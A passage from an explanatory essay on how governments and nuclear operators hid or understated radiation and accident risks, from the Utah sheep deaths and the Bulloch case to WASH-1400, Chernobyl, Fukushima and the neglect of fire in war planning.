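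Real inspectors would do better than random selection by choosing the most suspicious events, but reaching the right place would not guarantee proof. Seismic data could locate a test only to within about five miles, and the Rainier test had left its solid debris in an underground shell 55 feet in radius. Seismologists could improve all these odds, but they could not determine whether a 52 per cent chance of a visit was enough to deter Khrushchev.

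### The treaty of 1963

By 1963 a comprehensive ban would probably have lacked the votes in the US Senate even if the two sides had agreed on how many inspections to allow. In July Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to try once more for a full ban, but the negotiators gave that up within days and agreed on the text of a partial ban on 25 July. The treaty included no inspections or monitoring network, so each country would rely on its own instruments.

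The Joint Chiefs of Staff required an extensive programme of underground tests in return for supporting the treaty. Teller opposed the treaty even though it avoided the dispute over underground detection. He argued that the United States needed atmospheric tests to study the effects of weapons, so verification had never been his only objection. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons. Over the next three decades the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

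The dispute also transformed seismology. Before 1960, American support for basic research in the field was about $0.7 million a year. Berkner's panel recommended about $18 million, and the government provided it. Some of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations, whose earthquake records helped establish the theory that the continents move. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor tests as well as American negotiators had wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales calculate that the Geneva system, which was never built, would have monitored them about ten times better. In 1996 the United Nations adopted a comprehensive test ban treaty that included a network of 170 seismic stations. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

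## How governments hid radiation harm from the people exposed

Before the 1963 treaty moved American and Soviet tests underground, the United States had set off about a hundred nuclear explosions above ground in Nevada. People downwind who thought fallout had made them or their animals ill could prove little without help from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC ran the tests, measured the fallout, paid many of the scientists who studied it and decided which of their reports to classify. Outsiders could not easily check its figures, and a finding of harm would expose the AEC to lawsuits and possibly the loss of its test site.

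Officials can hide radiation harm without being callous. If they believe that weapons tests keep the country safe, they can come to see a claim for damages as a threat to national defence. Such claims are also easy to resist, because a cancer caused by fallout looks like any other cancer and may take decades to appear.

On 19 May 1953 the wind changed and carried the cloud from a 32-kiloton test, codenamed Harry, over St. George, Utah. *Damned Stupid Old Guinea Pigs* (Good, 2016) describes how Frank Butrico, the AEC's radiation monitor there, took dangerously high readings at about nine in the morning. The AEC advised residents to stay indoors only that afternoon, after the cloud had passed. Butrico showered and changed his clothes on advice from the test site, and later regretted not passing it on. His instructions were to tell people that radioactivity was "a little above normal" but not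 harmful. Three days later Eugene Zuckert, an AEC commissioner, warned that "a serious psychological problem has arisen" and that one more mishap could end testing in the United States.

### The Utah sheep

That spring, ranchers were walking their flocks from winter pasture in Nevada back to Cedar City, Utah. About 11,710 sheep were up to 160 miles north and east of the test site, and 1,420 lambing ewes and 2,970 new lambs died. These figures come from Christensen (1982), a ruling in *Bulloch v. United States* by A. Sherman Christensen, the federal judge who heard the ranchers' case twice, 26 years apart. Most of the fallout on the flocks came from the Harry test and an earlier one, Nancy, on 24 March.

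Government veterinarians reached Cedar City in early June. The ranchers had already disposed of the carcasses, so the veterinarians examined sick survivors. They found sores on the animals' faces and backs, and iodine-131 in their thyroid glands at 250 to 1,000 times the limit for humans, according to Deseret News' *Justice still eludes sheep ranchers* (1990). Robert Veenstra, an Army veterinarian, concluded that radiation was "at least a contributing factor". R. E. Thompsett, who ran an animal hospital at Los Alamos under an AEC contract, thought the sores matched those on cattle near the first atomic test in 1945. He also noted that one owner who had moved his flock away in February, before the tests, had seen no similar illness.

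According to *Downwind in Utah* (Kichas, 2015), a history based on state archives, the AEC immediately classified the veterinarians' reports and did not give them to the ranchers or the county. It then organised a second inquiry under Paul Pearson, the head of its biology branch, with Bernard Trum and John Rust, two Army officers from its research programme at Oak Ridge. The new team did not contact the first and concentrated on malnutrition. Stephen Brower, the county's agricultural agent, later recalled Pearson saying that the AEC could not risk setting a precedent by paying the ranchers, but might fund a study of the pasture. This is one man's memory, but the AEC did later provide $25,000 for such a study.

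Both teams met at Los Alamos in October 1953 and signed a short statement saying that most of the evidence suggested fallout was not the cause. Veenstra, Thompsett and Monroe Holmes, of the US Public Health Service, still had strong doubts. In January 1954 the AEC announced that radioactivity was "not responsible" for the deaths.

The AEC maintained in a staff paper that no sheep could have received more than 5 roentgens, a measure of exposure to radiation. Christensen later found that other information in the paper implied 30 to 100 roentgens, and possibly more. The paper also gave readings of 2 to 4 milliroentgens an hour on the sheep's backs but left out that investigators had taken them 26 days after exposure. By a common rule of thumb, radiation from fresh fallout weakens with time t in proportion to t^−1.2, so after 26 days it is about 1/400 as strong as it was after four hours. A reading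 of 2 milliroentgens an hour would then correspond to almost 1 roentgen an hour soon after the dust settled, or more if some of the dust had since fallen off.

The AEC also had experimental evidence from its Hanford plutonium works in Washington state, where scientists had been feeding iodine-131 to sheep since 1950. At one dose level, ewes had nine lambs, of which four were stillborn and the other five weighed about half as much as normal. The ewes gave too little milk to feed them. In Utah, Holmes had described full-term lambs that were half the normal size and mostly born dead, and whose mothers had little or no milk.

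Leo Bustad, who ran the experiments, nevertheless wrote in a paper attached to the AEC's public report that the Utah sheep showed none of the damage seen at Hanford. He cited the lamb study only in a footnote. Bustad later explained that the AEC had asked him to consider premature births. Utah had about 20 premature births, while more than 2,300 lambs died there after a normal pregnancy.

### The Bulloch case

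In February 1955 the ranchers sued. Their lawyer, Dan Bushnell, had already obtained the first reports by Veenstra and Thompsett from the AEC's Las Vegas office, so classification had not kept everything from the ranchers. But the reports would be much weaker evidence if Veenstra and Thompsett changed their minds.

Trum, who was helping to prepare the government's defence, wrote to Veenstra in March that he did not want to enter the case "divided within our own Corps", then visited him for three hours. On 7 April Veenstra wrote a letter standing by his opinion, marked it as not sent, and had it handed to a government lawyer. The same day he wrote another letter abandoning that opinion. In May Trum sent Thompsett a "model letter" that withdrew Thompsett's diagnosis, and invited him to adjust the style. Thompsett, whose animal hospital depended on AEC money, signed it with minor changes.

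The ranchers asked the government in writing whether anyone involved in the investigation had disagreed with the AEC's report. The government replied that it knew of nobody "who now disagrees". According to Deseret News, the ranchers also asked whether any of the sheep had shown abnormal radioactivity, and the government answered "No".

At the trial in September 1956, Bushnell accused the AEC of a cover-up. Christensen found this hard to believe, because investigators who hid fallout strong enough to kill sheep would also be endangering people. When he asked whether Bushnell really wanted him to believe that the investigators were not giving their honest opinions, Bushnell said, "I do." In his judgment, *Bulloch v. United States* (1956), Christensen criticised the AEC for not warning the herders of the tests. But he accepted its experts' view that fallout could not have harmed the sheep,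 and noted that two of the three veterinarians who first suspected radiation had come to question their diagnosis.

Congressional hearings in 1979 revealed secret files, and the ranchers went back to court. In August 1982 Christensen ruled that the government had committed fraud on the court by pressuring witnesses, withholding the lamb study and answering questions deceptively. He found no "centralized planning in high places" and no motive of personal gain. Officials had wanted to protect a testing programme they thought the country needed.

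Trum seems to have believed that laboratory analysis of tissue should settle the matter and that the veterinarians' impressions would only confuse the court. That looks more like motivated reasoning than lying. The written answers are harder to excuse. The ranchers had asked about the past, and whoever put the word "now" into the reply probably knew that someone had disagreed. Veenstra still disagreed, and he said so at the trial.

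A panel of appeal judges overturned the ruling in 1983 (Seth, 1983, *Bulloch v. United States*), and the full appeals court did the same by five votes to two in 1985. Seth argued in the majority opinion that the ranchers could have used all the same data and witnesses in 1956 (Seth, 1985, *Bulloch v. United States*). Seth wrote that the Hanford results had been public since 1953, that the AEC had only ever revised its dose estimates upward, and that the supposed conspirators had denied under oath that they pressured anyone. But Christensen had found that Bustad did not publish his full lamb results until 1957.

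Judge McKay argued in dissent that the majority should have asked whether the government had tried to hide the evidence, regardless of whether a more diligent lawyer could have found it. He also objected that appeal judges who had only read the papers were overruling the judge who had heard the witnesses. In 1986 the Supreme Court let the decision stand. The appeals court majority had a fair point about Bushnell, who could have questioned Thompsett much harder. But the ruling mainly protects the finality of old judgments, and it does not explain away the model letter.

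Scientists still disagreed about what killed the sheep. The government's experts had blamed cold weather, poor grazing and disease. They pointed out that the Utah ewes' thyroids looked normal, unlike those of the ewes at Hanford, and that the herders and their dogs had stayed well. Two later dose reconstructions also supported the AEC. But Harold Knapp, a former AEC analyst, calculated that contaminated grass had given the ewes' intestines thousands of rads. A few hundred rads to the whole body can kill a person. In 1979 Donald Fredrickson, the director of the National Institutes of Health, testified that it would have been "extremely difficult, probably impossible" to conclude that radiation had not contributed. A House subcommittee decided that fallout was "more likely than not" to blame, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests*.

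Fallout lands unevenly and nobody recorded exactly where each flock had grazed, so no calculation can settle the dispute. Radiation probably contributed to the deaths, especially among the lambs, but nobody can say how much. The AEC could reasonably have told the ranchers that the cause was uncertain, but it had no good grounds for telling them that fallout was not involved.

### The memo of 1947

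The AEC had worried about lawsuits since its first months. During and just after the war, Manhattan Project doctors had injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. They did not expect the patients to benefit. In December 1946 a medical official recommended releasing a report on two of the cases because it contained nothing the secrecy rules protected. An AEC reviewer refused in February 1947 because publication might lead to a "devastating lawsuit", according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *The AEC's Reaction*.

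In a memo dated 17 April 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood told Atomic Energy Commission staff to classify as secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (Deseret News, 1994) quoted the memo when investigators released it.

In the same year, the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, required doctors to obtain patients' consent and to have some hope of helping them. The AEC also used these rules to decide which experiments it could make public, and it kept the plutonium injections secret because they had broken both rules. Scientists based safety procedures on the results, but the public could not obtain the full report until 1971.

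The AEC's public relations and insurance staff reviewed medical papers before release until at least 1949. The notes to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report* quote an insurance official who thought one paper might "arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees. The best defence of these officials, also given in the notes, is that some may have thought losing public support would itself endanger national security. If so, they were sincere, but the same reasoning would let an agency classify almost anything embarrassing.

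President Clinton set up the committee in 1994 to investigate the experiments, and it reported in 1995. It found that AEC officials had privately justified secrecy on grounds of public relations and legal liability while publicly saying that secrecy should be limited to national security. After a 1951 presidential order restricted classification to security matters, officials sometimes told researchers that information was unclassified but that they should still keep it from the press.

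The AEC denied that it sponsored human experiments, even though one of its divisions was advertising their success. Researchers measuring fallout in human bones used a cover story to collect the bodies of stillborn babies. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found documents from the early 1950s that gave public relations as a reason for this secrecy, but it had trouble finding any that gave a security reason, and surviving participants could not easily think of one.

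The committee found that after about 1950 the government rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people, and that by 1955 less than 5 per cent of the AEC's medical programme was secret. It also accepted that some secrets were justified. But it warned that secrecy brings immediate benefits and later drawbacks, which makes it attractive to short-termist officials. For example, the reviewers of 1947 avoided a lawsuit, but their successors had to explain the plutonium injections to a much angrier public.

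### Windscale and Kyshtym

British and Soviet officials faced the same choice within two weeks of each other in 1957. On 10 October a reactor core caught fire at Windscale, a plant in north-west England that made plutonium for British bombs. The authorities soon banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles around the plant because of iodine-131 contamination. Utah had no such ban in 1953. Yet Arthur Wolff, who was among the first to investigate the sheep deaths, wrote in 1962 that milk from around Cedar City would have contained comparable amounts of iodine. Good quotes his explanation that "no one was looking at the internal exposure picture then".

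Sir William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's atomic bomb, chaired the inquiry into the Windscale fire. His committee interviewed 37 people and finished its work on 26 October, according to the notes to the reprinted *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017). It criticised the staff's judgement, but also the plant's instruments and organisation. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told his cabinet that publishing the report would not be in the public interest. On 8 November the government published a separate account based on it, and officials tried to recover every copy of the original. The public first saw Penney's report in January 1988.

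When the files opened, a spokesman for Britain's Atomic Energy Authority said that the main concern had been how Americans would react. Macmillan was trying to persuade Congress to resume sharing nuclear secrets with Britain, which Congress had barred in 1946 and would allow again in 1958. But the Los Angeles Times' *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* reports that a team of American atomic officials received the inquiry's findings at the time. Macmillan may have been less worried about American experts than about newspapers and members of Congress. The inquiry's report threatened a real defence interest, but only by making Britain look careless.

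In 1988, when the newspaper called Windscale the worst nuclear accident before Chernobyl, the Soviet Union had still not admitted to a worse one. On 29 September 1957 a waste tank exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals after its cooling system failed. Most of the radioactive material fell nearby, and the rest drifted about 200 miles to the north-east. The plant and its town were secret and appeared on no public map, so the accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym.

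Soviet authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area over the next two years, generally without telling them why. Some villagers left within days, while others kept eating local food for months. A regional newspaper explained the strange colours in the sky as northern lights. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in Britain, described the accident in a magazine article. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA had received reports of an accident years before but had said nothing publicly, perhaps to protect its sources or to avoid alarming Americans about nuclear power. The Soviet government acknowledged the explosion in 1989.

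### Security or reputation

One way to tell whether a secret protected a country is to ask who could have used the information. The AEC had good reason to guard detailed analyses of fallout, which can contain clues to a bomb's design. But the Soviet Union would have gained little from knowing how much radioactive iodine was in a sheep's thyroid, and the ranchers needed that measurement to win in court.

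| What officials hid | Possible security reason | Other reasons | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections | Weak, since an official had cleared one report for release | Lawsuits and public opinion | Main report available from 1971 |
| First reports on the Utah sheep | None apparent | Fear of setting a precedent and losing the test site | Mostly 1979, though the ranchers' lawyer had two reports by 1955 |
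| Penney report on Windscale | Nuclear cooperation with the United States | Britain's reputation for competence | 1988 |
| Kyshtym explosion | Hiding a plutonium plant | Probably prestige and fear of public alarm | 1976 from Medvedev, 1989 officially |

The Soviet Union had the strongest security reason for secrecy, because the plant's location was a military secret. That could justify silence abroad, but not leaving villagers to eat contaminated food. Soviet officials could have told them to leave at once without saying what the plant made. The AEC could have told people in St. George to wash and throw away their milk without revealing anything about the bomb.

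### How many people were harmed

Nobody knows how many people fallout and accidents like these have killed. Scientists can estimate the average dose to a population and multiply it by the risk observed in people who received larger doses, such as survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This gives a rough total but does not identify any of the victims, and it depends on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose even when doses are small. In 1997 the US National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine-131 from the Nevada tests could give 10,000 to 75,000 Americans thyroid cancer, which most people survive.

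Counting actual cases is also difficult. Weiss (1965), in *Leukemia Mortality in Southwestern Utah*, studied deaths from 1950 to 1964 in two counties with about 20,000 people in total. American death rates at the time would predict about 20 leukaemia deaths in a group that size over 15 years, but chance could easily produce anything from 11 to 29. If fallout had raised the risk by a quarter, it would have caused about five extra deaths, too few to distinguish from chance. AEC officials who saw a draft attacked its science and proposed changes to its wording, and the Public Health Service did not publish the study. Weiss's numbers were small, but that was a reason to do a larger study.

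Larger studies came much later. In 1990 Walter Stevens and colleagues compared 1,177 people who had died of leukaemia in Utah with 5,330 who had died of other causes. They found a weak link between fallout and leukaemia that could have been due to chance. The link was much clearer for acute leukaemia in people exposed before age 20, as radiation scientists would expect.

The best-known story about fallout victims is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds. In 1954 John Wayne and a film crew spent three months near St. George making *The Conqueror*. Of the 220 people involved, 91 (41 per cent) later developed cancer, but Good notes that 38 to 44 per cent of people develop cancer at some point in their lives.

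Estimates of the eventual number of cancers from Windscale range from dozens to about 240. The toll from Kyshtym is even harder to estimate, partly because the same plant had been dumping waste into a local river since 1949. Secrecy adds to the uncertainty because officials who wanted to avoid alarm had little reason to measure people's doses while they still could.

### Compensation

Courts usually compensate people only if they can show that the defendant more likely than not caused their illness. If fallout multiplies the risk of a disease by r, then (r − 1)/r of the cases among exposed people would not have happened without it. For a 25 per cent increase in risk, that is one case in five. Each patient's illness then probably has another cause, so under a strict version of the rule the government would pay nobody, even if it had made hundreds of people ill.

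Residents sued anyway. In *Allen v. United States*, 24 plaintiffs represented about 1,200 people with cancer and other illnesses, or their survivors. Judge Bruce Jenkins awarded damages to some of them in 1984, but the Tenth Circuit reversed his decision in *Allen v. United States* (1987). It held that the law protected the government from lawsuits over policy choices, including how the AEC had planned for public safety. Christensen had rejected a similar defence in the sheep case. In January 1988, the Supreme Court refused to hear the residents' appeal.

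Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990. Seegmiller, in *Nuclear Testing and the Downwinders*, quotes the act's apology to people whom the government had exposed to risk "to serve the national security interests of the United States". Claimants qualify if they were in a listed place at a listed time and developed a listed disease. As Silversmith explains, they do not have to prove that radiation caused it. The act therefore also pays many people who would have fallen ill anyway, which is hard to avoid because nobody can tell them apart from the people whom radiation made ill.

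The programme stopped accepting claims in June 2024, after Congress failed to renew it. Congress revived and expanded it on 4 July 2025. Eligible people downwind of the tests now receive $100,000, up from $50,000, according to TCHealth's *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*. The new law also covers people in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska who became ill after living near nuclear waste. Legis1 reports more than 23,000 claims from this group. Claims close at the end of 2027, according to Lerew's *What Happens if You Miss the RECA Filing Deadline?* (2026). A draft of the original act would also have paid the sheep ranchers, but the House Judiciary Committee removed that provision in 1990.

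## What official risk calculations left out

Officials can understate a danger by leaving something out of a calculation, even if they hide no documents. A risk figure depends on someone's decisions about which accidents and harms to count, although it looks like a measurement.

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US reactor regulator, describes how analysts calculate risk by asking what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. If each possible failure i has a yearly probability pᵢ and would kill cᵢ people, the expected number of deaths a year is R = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ. For a complicated machine, engineers use fault trees to estimate the probabilities. These are diagrams that trace a disaster back to the failure of individual parts. Engineers add the probabilities of rare failures if any one of them would be enough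 to cause the disaster, and multiply them if all must happen together. Multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent.

Suppose a reactor loses outside power once every ten years and has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both generators fail in one of every 10,000 outages, and the core melts once in 100,000 years. But both generators are in the basement, and once in 1,000 years a flood cuts the outside power and disables both. The table assumes that a meltdown kills 1,000 people.

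| Way to fail | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Power fails and both generators fail separately | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 |
| Flood cuts power and drowns both generators | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Total | about 1 in 990 | 1.01 |

An analyst who forgot that a flood could disable both generators in the basement would report about a hundredth of the true risk. The incomplete figure would also misdirect spending, because adding a third generator in the same basement would cut the calculated risk by 99 per cent but the true risk by only about 1 per cent.

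Shared causes can be more ordinary than floods. Bartel gives the example of two pumps that fail because of the same maintenance mistake. If one in ten generator failures had a shared cause like this, both generators would fail about one time in 1,000, rather than one in 10,000.

An agency that wants a low risk figure therefore has many ways to produce one. Its analysts can omit a cause because nobody has shown that it is likely, treat failures as independent because nobody has measured the connection between them, or give a harm no weight because it is hard to estimate. If the figure is still too high, the agency can decline to publish it. An agency can also make any of these choices honestly, because no analysis can include everything.

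### American reactor studies

In 1957 Congress was considering a law on who would pay for a reactor accident, and asked the AEC how bad one could be. Its report, WASH-740, estimated that a sudden loss of cooling water, followed by the failure of the emergency cooling and the containment building, could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that the AEC polled experts, some of whom refused to give a number, and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year, while admitting that nobody knew the real figure.

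WASH-740 became a favourite of the AEC's critics, and in 1964 the congressional committee on atomic energy, which supported nuclear power, asked for an update. Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, warned that the results might be worse because reactors had grown. The new estimates were worse, at 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage, according to Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

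The AEC then looked for a probability low enough to put these numbers in perspective. One estimate, based on very little operating experience, was that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which could mean up to two a year with 1,000 reactors. Another estimate put the odds between one in 100 million and one in 10,000 trillion per year. Regulatory staff considered both estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

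Bartel attributes this decision both to the update's flaws and to its likely effect on public opinion. There was a reasonable argument against publishing a worst case without a credible probability, but the AEC had published one in 1957, when the estimated consequences were smaller. It did tell the congressional committee that the consequences had grown. It later refused requests for the report from opponents of nuclear power and from Senator Mike Gravel, and released it in 1973 only after a lawyer threatened to sue.

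Manufacturers also had reasons to prefer small probabilities. In 1969 a consultant, E. P. Epler, warned that a reactor's emergency shutdown system might fail about once in every thousand times it was needed. General Electric put the chance of an accident of this kind at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Getting a number that small requires assuming that almost nothing could disable all the parts of the system together, but a manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

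In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to calculate the risk properly with fault trees. Wellock draws on a notebook in which Tom Murley, an AEC staff member, recorded what the agency's leaders hoped for. The general manager thought the study would "bury WASH-740". James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, resisted any estimate of consequences and remarked, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He gave way in May 1973, after Rasmussen, who had done little of the fault-tree work by then, gave a rough guess that the chance of a serious meltdown was one in a million.

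The Reactor Safety Study's draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core-melting accident at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, nearly 60 times higher than the familiar estimate of one in a million. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, and little of it from the huge pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on. But the study team also thought that most meltdowns would do much less harm than WASH-740 had assumed.

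The final report, WASH-1400, appeared in October 1975 under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over the AEC's safety work that year. Its summary did not convey these surprises. The NRC wrote that non-nuclear events were "about 10,000 times more likely" to kill large numbers of people than nuclear plants were. The summary compared plane crashes, whose frequency is well known, with reactor accidents, whose frequency the team had calculated from uncertain data on just two reactors.

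After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis and his colleagues praised fault trees and recommended using them more. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but thought the team had greatly understated the uncertainty, partly because the team could not quantify the risk of several failures sharing one cause. The team had also assumed unrealistically good evacuations and given too little weight to fires and earthquakes. Lewis told the commissioners that the study's summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe. On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable.

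Ten weeks after the NRC discredited WASH-1400 for overstating reactor safety, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Backup pumps failed to deliver water because of a maintenance error, and a relief valve stuck open while the operators' instruments indicated that it had closed. WASH-1400 had identified this kind of accident, a small leak made worse by human error, as important, but the NRC had made little use of the study's warnings.

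WASH-1400 does not seem to be a simple case of motivated reasoning. The AEC's leaders plainly wanted a particular conclusion, and Ramey added the comparisons with everyday risks that later went into the summary. But the method was explicit enough to produce results that contradicted the people who had funded it. Wellock, the NRC's own historian, may be generous to a technique the agency now depends on, but the 1974 figure supports his account.

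In 2000 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the nuclear industry, complained that later studies assumed plants always obeyed safety rules, although inspectors reported more than 1,000 violations a year. The studies also treated reactor vessels as unbreakable, even though one plant, Yankee Rowe, had closed because its vessel was becoming brittle. These criticisms of the total risk estimates are fair, but they apply less to comparisons between designs.

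### The RBMK reactor and Chernobyl

American engineers argued in public hearings about what their risk calculations left out, but the Soviet designers of the RBMK reactor knew about faults that its operators did not understand.

In most Western reactors, water both cools the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons and the water mainly absorbs them. When the water turns to steam, it absorbs fewer neutrons, so the power rises and more water boils. An accident at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had shown how hard this could make the reactor to control, but the authorities did not share the details with staff elsewhere.

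The control rods had another fault. A length of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod. When operators lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly increased the power there. If many rods went in together, an emergency shutdown could therefore speed up the reaction at first. Physicists saw this effect during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The designers told other plants about it and planned to change the rods and restrict how far operators could raise them, but they did neither before the accident. The operating instructions did not include the warning.

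On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Ukraine were running a delayed safety test at low power with nearly all the control rods raised. They pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds the reactor exploded.

That August, Soviet officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the operators were mainly to blame, and its safety advisers largely accepted this. But the advisers' second report, INSAG-7 (1992), put much more weight on the design and said the shutdown itself might have been decisive. It also described a widespread belief among Soviet specialists that the conditions in which the rods became dangerous would never arise.

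The operators at Chernobyl had broken rules, including one that required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. But the instructions presented this rule mainly as a way to control how power was distributed, and did not explain that the emergency shutdown depended on it. A risk calculation that counted the shutdown system as a reliable last defence would have been wrong in exactly the situation where operators needed that system.

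The designers' silence before 1986 looks like wishful thinking, helped by habitual secrecy. The explanation given to the IAEA is harder to excuse because, according to Serhii Plokhy's history *Chernobyl* (2018), Soviet leaders had privately discussed the reactor's design faults in July 1986.

### The tsunami estimates before Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, resembled the flood example. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared it for a tsunami of just under 6 metres. Most of the emergency generators were in basements.

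In 2002 a Japanese government panel of earthquake experts concluded that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the deep trench off the coast, including the stretch opposite Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied this finding to the plant and calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres. Executives asked a civil engineering society to study the method further, and did not strengthen the plant's defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant's outside power. Waves of about 14 metres then left only one of its 13 emergency generators able to supply electricity, and three reactor cores melted.

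In July 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. It also found that in 1993, when officials were considering whether plants should prepare for a long blackout, they asked the power companies to help explain why this was unnecessary. The companies would have had to pay for the preparations.

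TEPCO argued that the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate came from a hypothetical earthquake and that experts disagreed about whether one could happen there. Japanese courts have mostly accepted this. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on criminal charges, and in June the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for executives to pay the company 13 trillion yen. The actual earthquake was also much larger than the one TEPCO had modelled.

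TEPCO's executives doubted the estimate of a 15.7-metre wave but not the estimate of 6 metres, which was also uncertain. They had no proof of the higher figure, and asking for more research on a surprising result is normal, but its uncertainty was a poor reason to keep relying on the lower one. Without settling the scientific argument, TEPCO could have made the generators and switchboards watertight, or moved some of them uphill, for much less than the price of a sea wall. Even a 2 per cent chance of such a wave over the life of the plant would have justified that.

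### Fire damage and the 1961 war plan

Reactor engineers sometimes omitted causes of accidents from their risk calculations. For decades, American nuclear war planners calculated blast damage in great detail but left out fire, one of the main effects of their weapons, although fire had burned the centre of Hiroshima. The sociologist Lynn Eden asks why in *Whole World on Fire* (2004).

Eden attributes the neglect of fire damage mostly to habit. Before the Second World War, American air officers had planned to destroy particular factories with high explosive, and their analysts learned to measure blast. During the war they also employed fire engineers, who helped plan the burning of Japanese cities, but most of these engineers left afterwards. The blast specialists stayed on, received funding for tests, and produced handbooks that gave every type of structure a numerical rating for blast resistance.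 No comparable method existed for fire, so planners regarded fire damage as unpredictable and therefore funded little research that might have produced such a method.

Leaving out fire damage became a more serious omission as bombs grew. The distance at which blast destroys a building grows roughly with the cube root of a weapon's yield, so the area destroyed grows as the 2/3 power. The intensity of heat falls with the square of distance, so in clear air the area exposed to enough heat to start fires grows in proportion to the yield. A bomb 100 times as powerful as another therefore destroys about 22 times the area by blast but can ignite about 100 times the area. Haze reduces the area ignited, but Eden concludes that large weapons would usually destroy considerably more of a city by fire than by blast.

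The planners had a reasonable argument for leaving out fire damage, because they had to be sure of destroying a target and fire damage might not occur. Whether fires start and merge depends on the weather, the buildings and their contents. Hiroshima had a firestorm, in which many fires join and draw in strong winds, but Nagasaki, with its hills and scattered buildings, did not.

But this kind of caution does not suit an estimate of how many people a war would kill, which needs the most likely figure and a range around it. Leaving fire out amounts to estimating that it would kill no one, which is not sensible. Blast, like fire, varies with terrain and construction, so it is also less predictable than the handbooks suggested. The physicist Harold Brode and his colleagues, working for the Pentagon in the 1980s, concluded that planners could predict the fires from large weapons about as well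 as blast. Officials came close to adding fire to their calculations in the early 1990s and then dropped the idea.

Leaving out fire also made each target seem to need more or larger bombs, which suited an air force that wanted both. Eden does not think anyone left fire out for that purpose, and the planners' training is enough to explain the omission. But the air force's interests may help explain why nobody hurried to correct it.

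The first integrated American plan for nuclear war, which took effect in 1961, called for sending more than 3,000 nuclear weapons to about 1,000 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies if the United States used its whole force. That spring Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst advising the Pentagon, drafted a question for the White House to put to the Joint Chiefs of Staff about how many people the plan would kill. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Ellsberg recalls the answer as a graph that began at 275 million dead in the Soviet Union and China and rose to 325 million after six months. Further answers added about 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe and perhaps 200 million more from fallout in neutral and American-allied countries, depending on the wind.

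The Joint Chiefs estimated about 600 million deaths, a fifth of the people then alive, not counting any Americans killed in retaliation. Ellsberg reported this figure decades later, after he had become a fierce critic of the plan, but other accounts give a similar figure for the Soviet Union and China alone, 285 million dead. The Joint Chiefs evidently had no difficulty producing the numbers, but they did not include deaths from fire. Ellsberg thinks the true toll would have been over a billion.

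These omissions continued after the Cold War. In 2023 the US National Academies found that the Pentagon's models still concentrated on immediate effects and military objectives, and listed fires among the effects that needed better study. Diaz-Maurin (2024), in *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war*, also quotes testimony to the Academies from Christopher Yeaw, of a research institute sponsored by the US nuclear command, who warned against giving Russia and China the impression that concern about the environment had left the United States "self-deterred". His argument is coherent as advice about what to tell an adversary, but it becomes dangerous if it also determines what a government is willing to find out.

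### The UN panel on the effects of nuclear war

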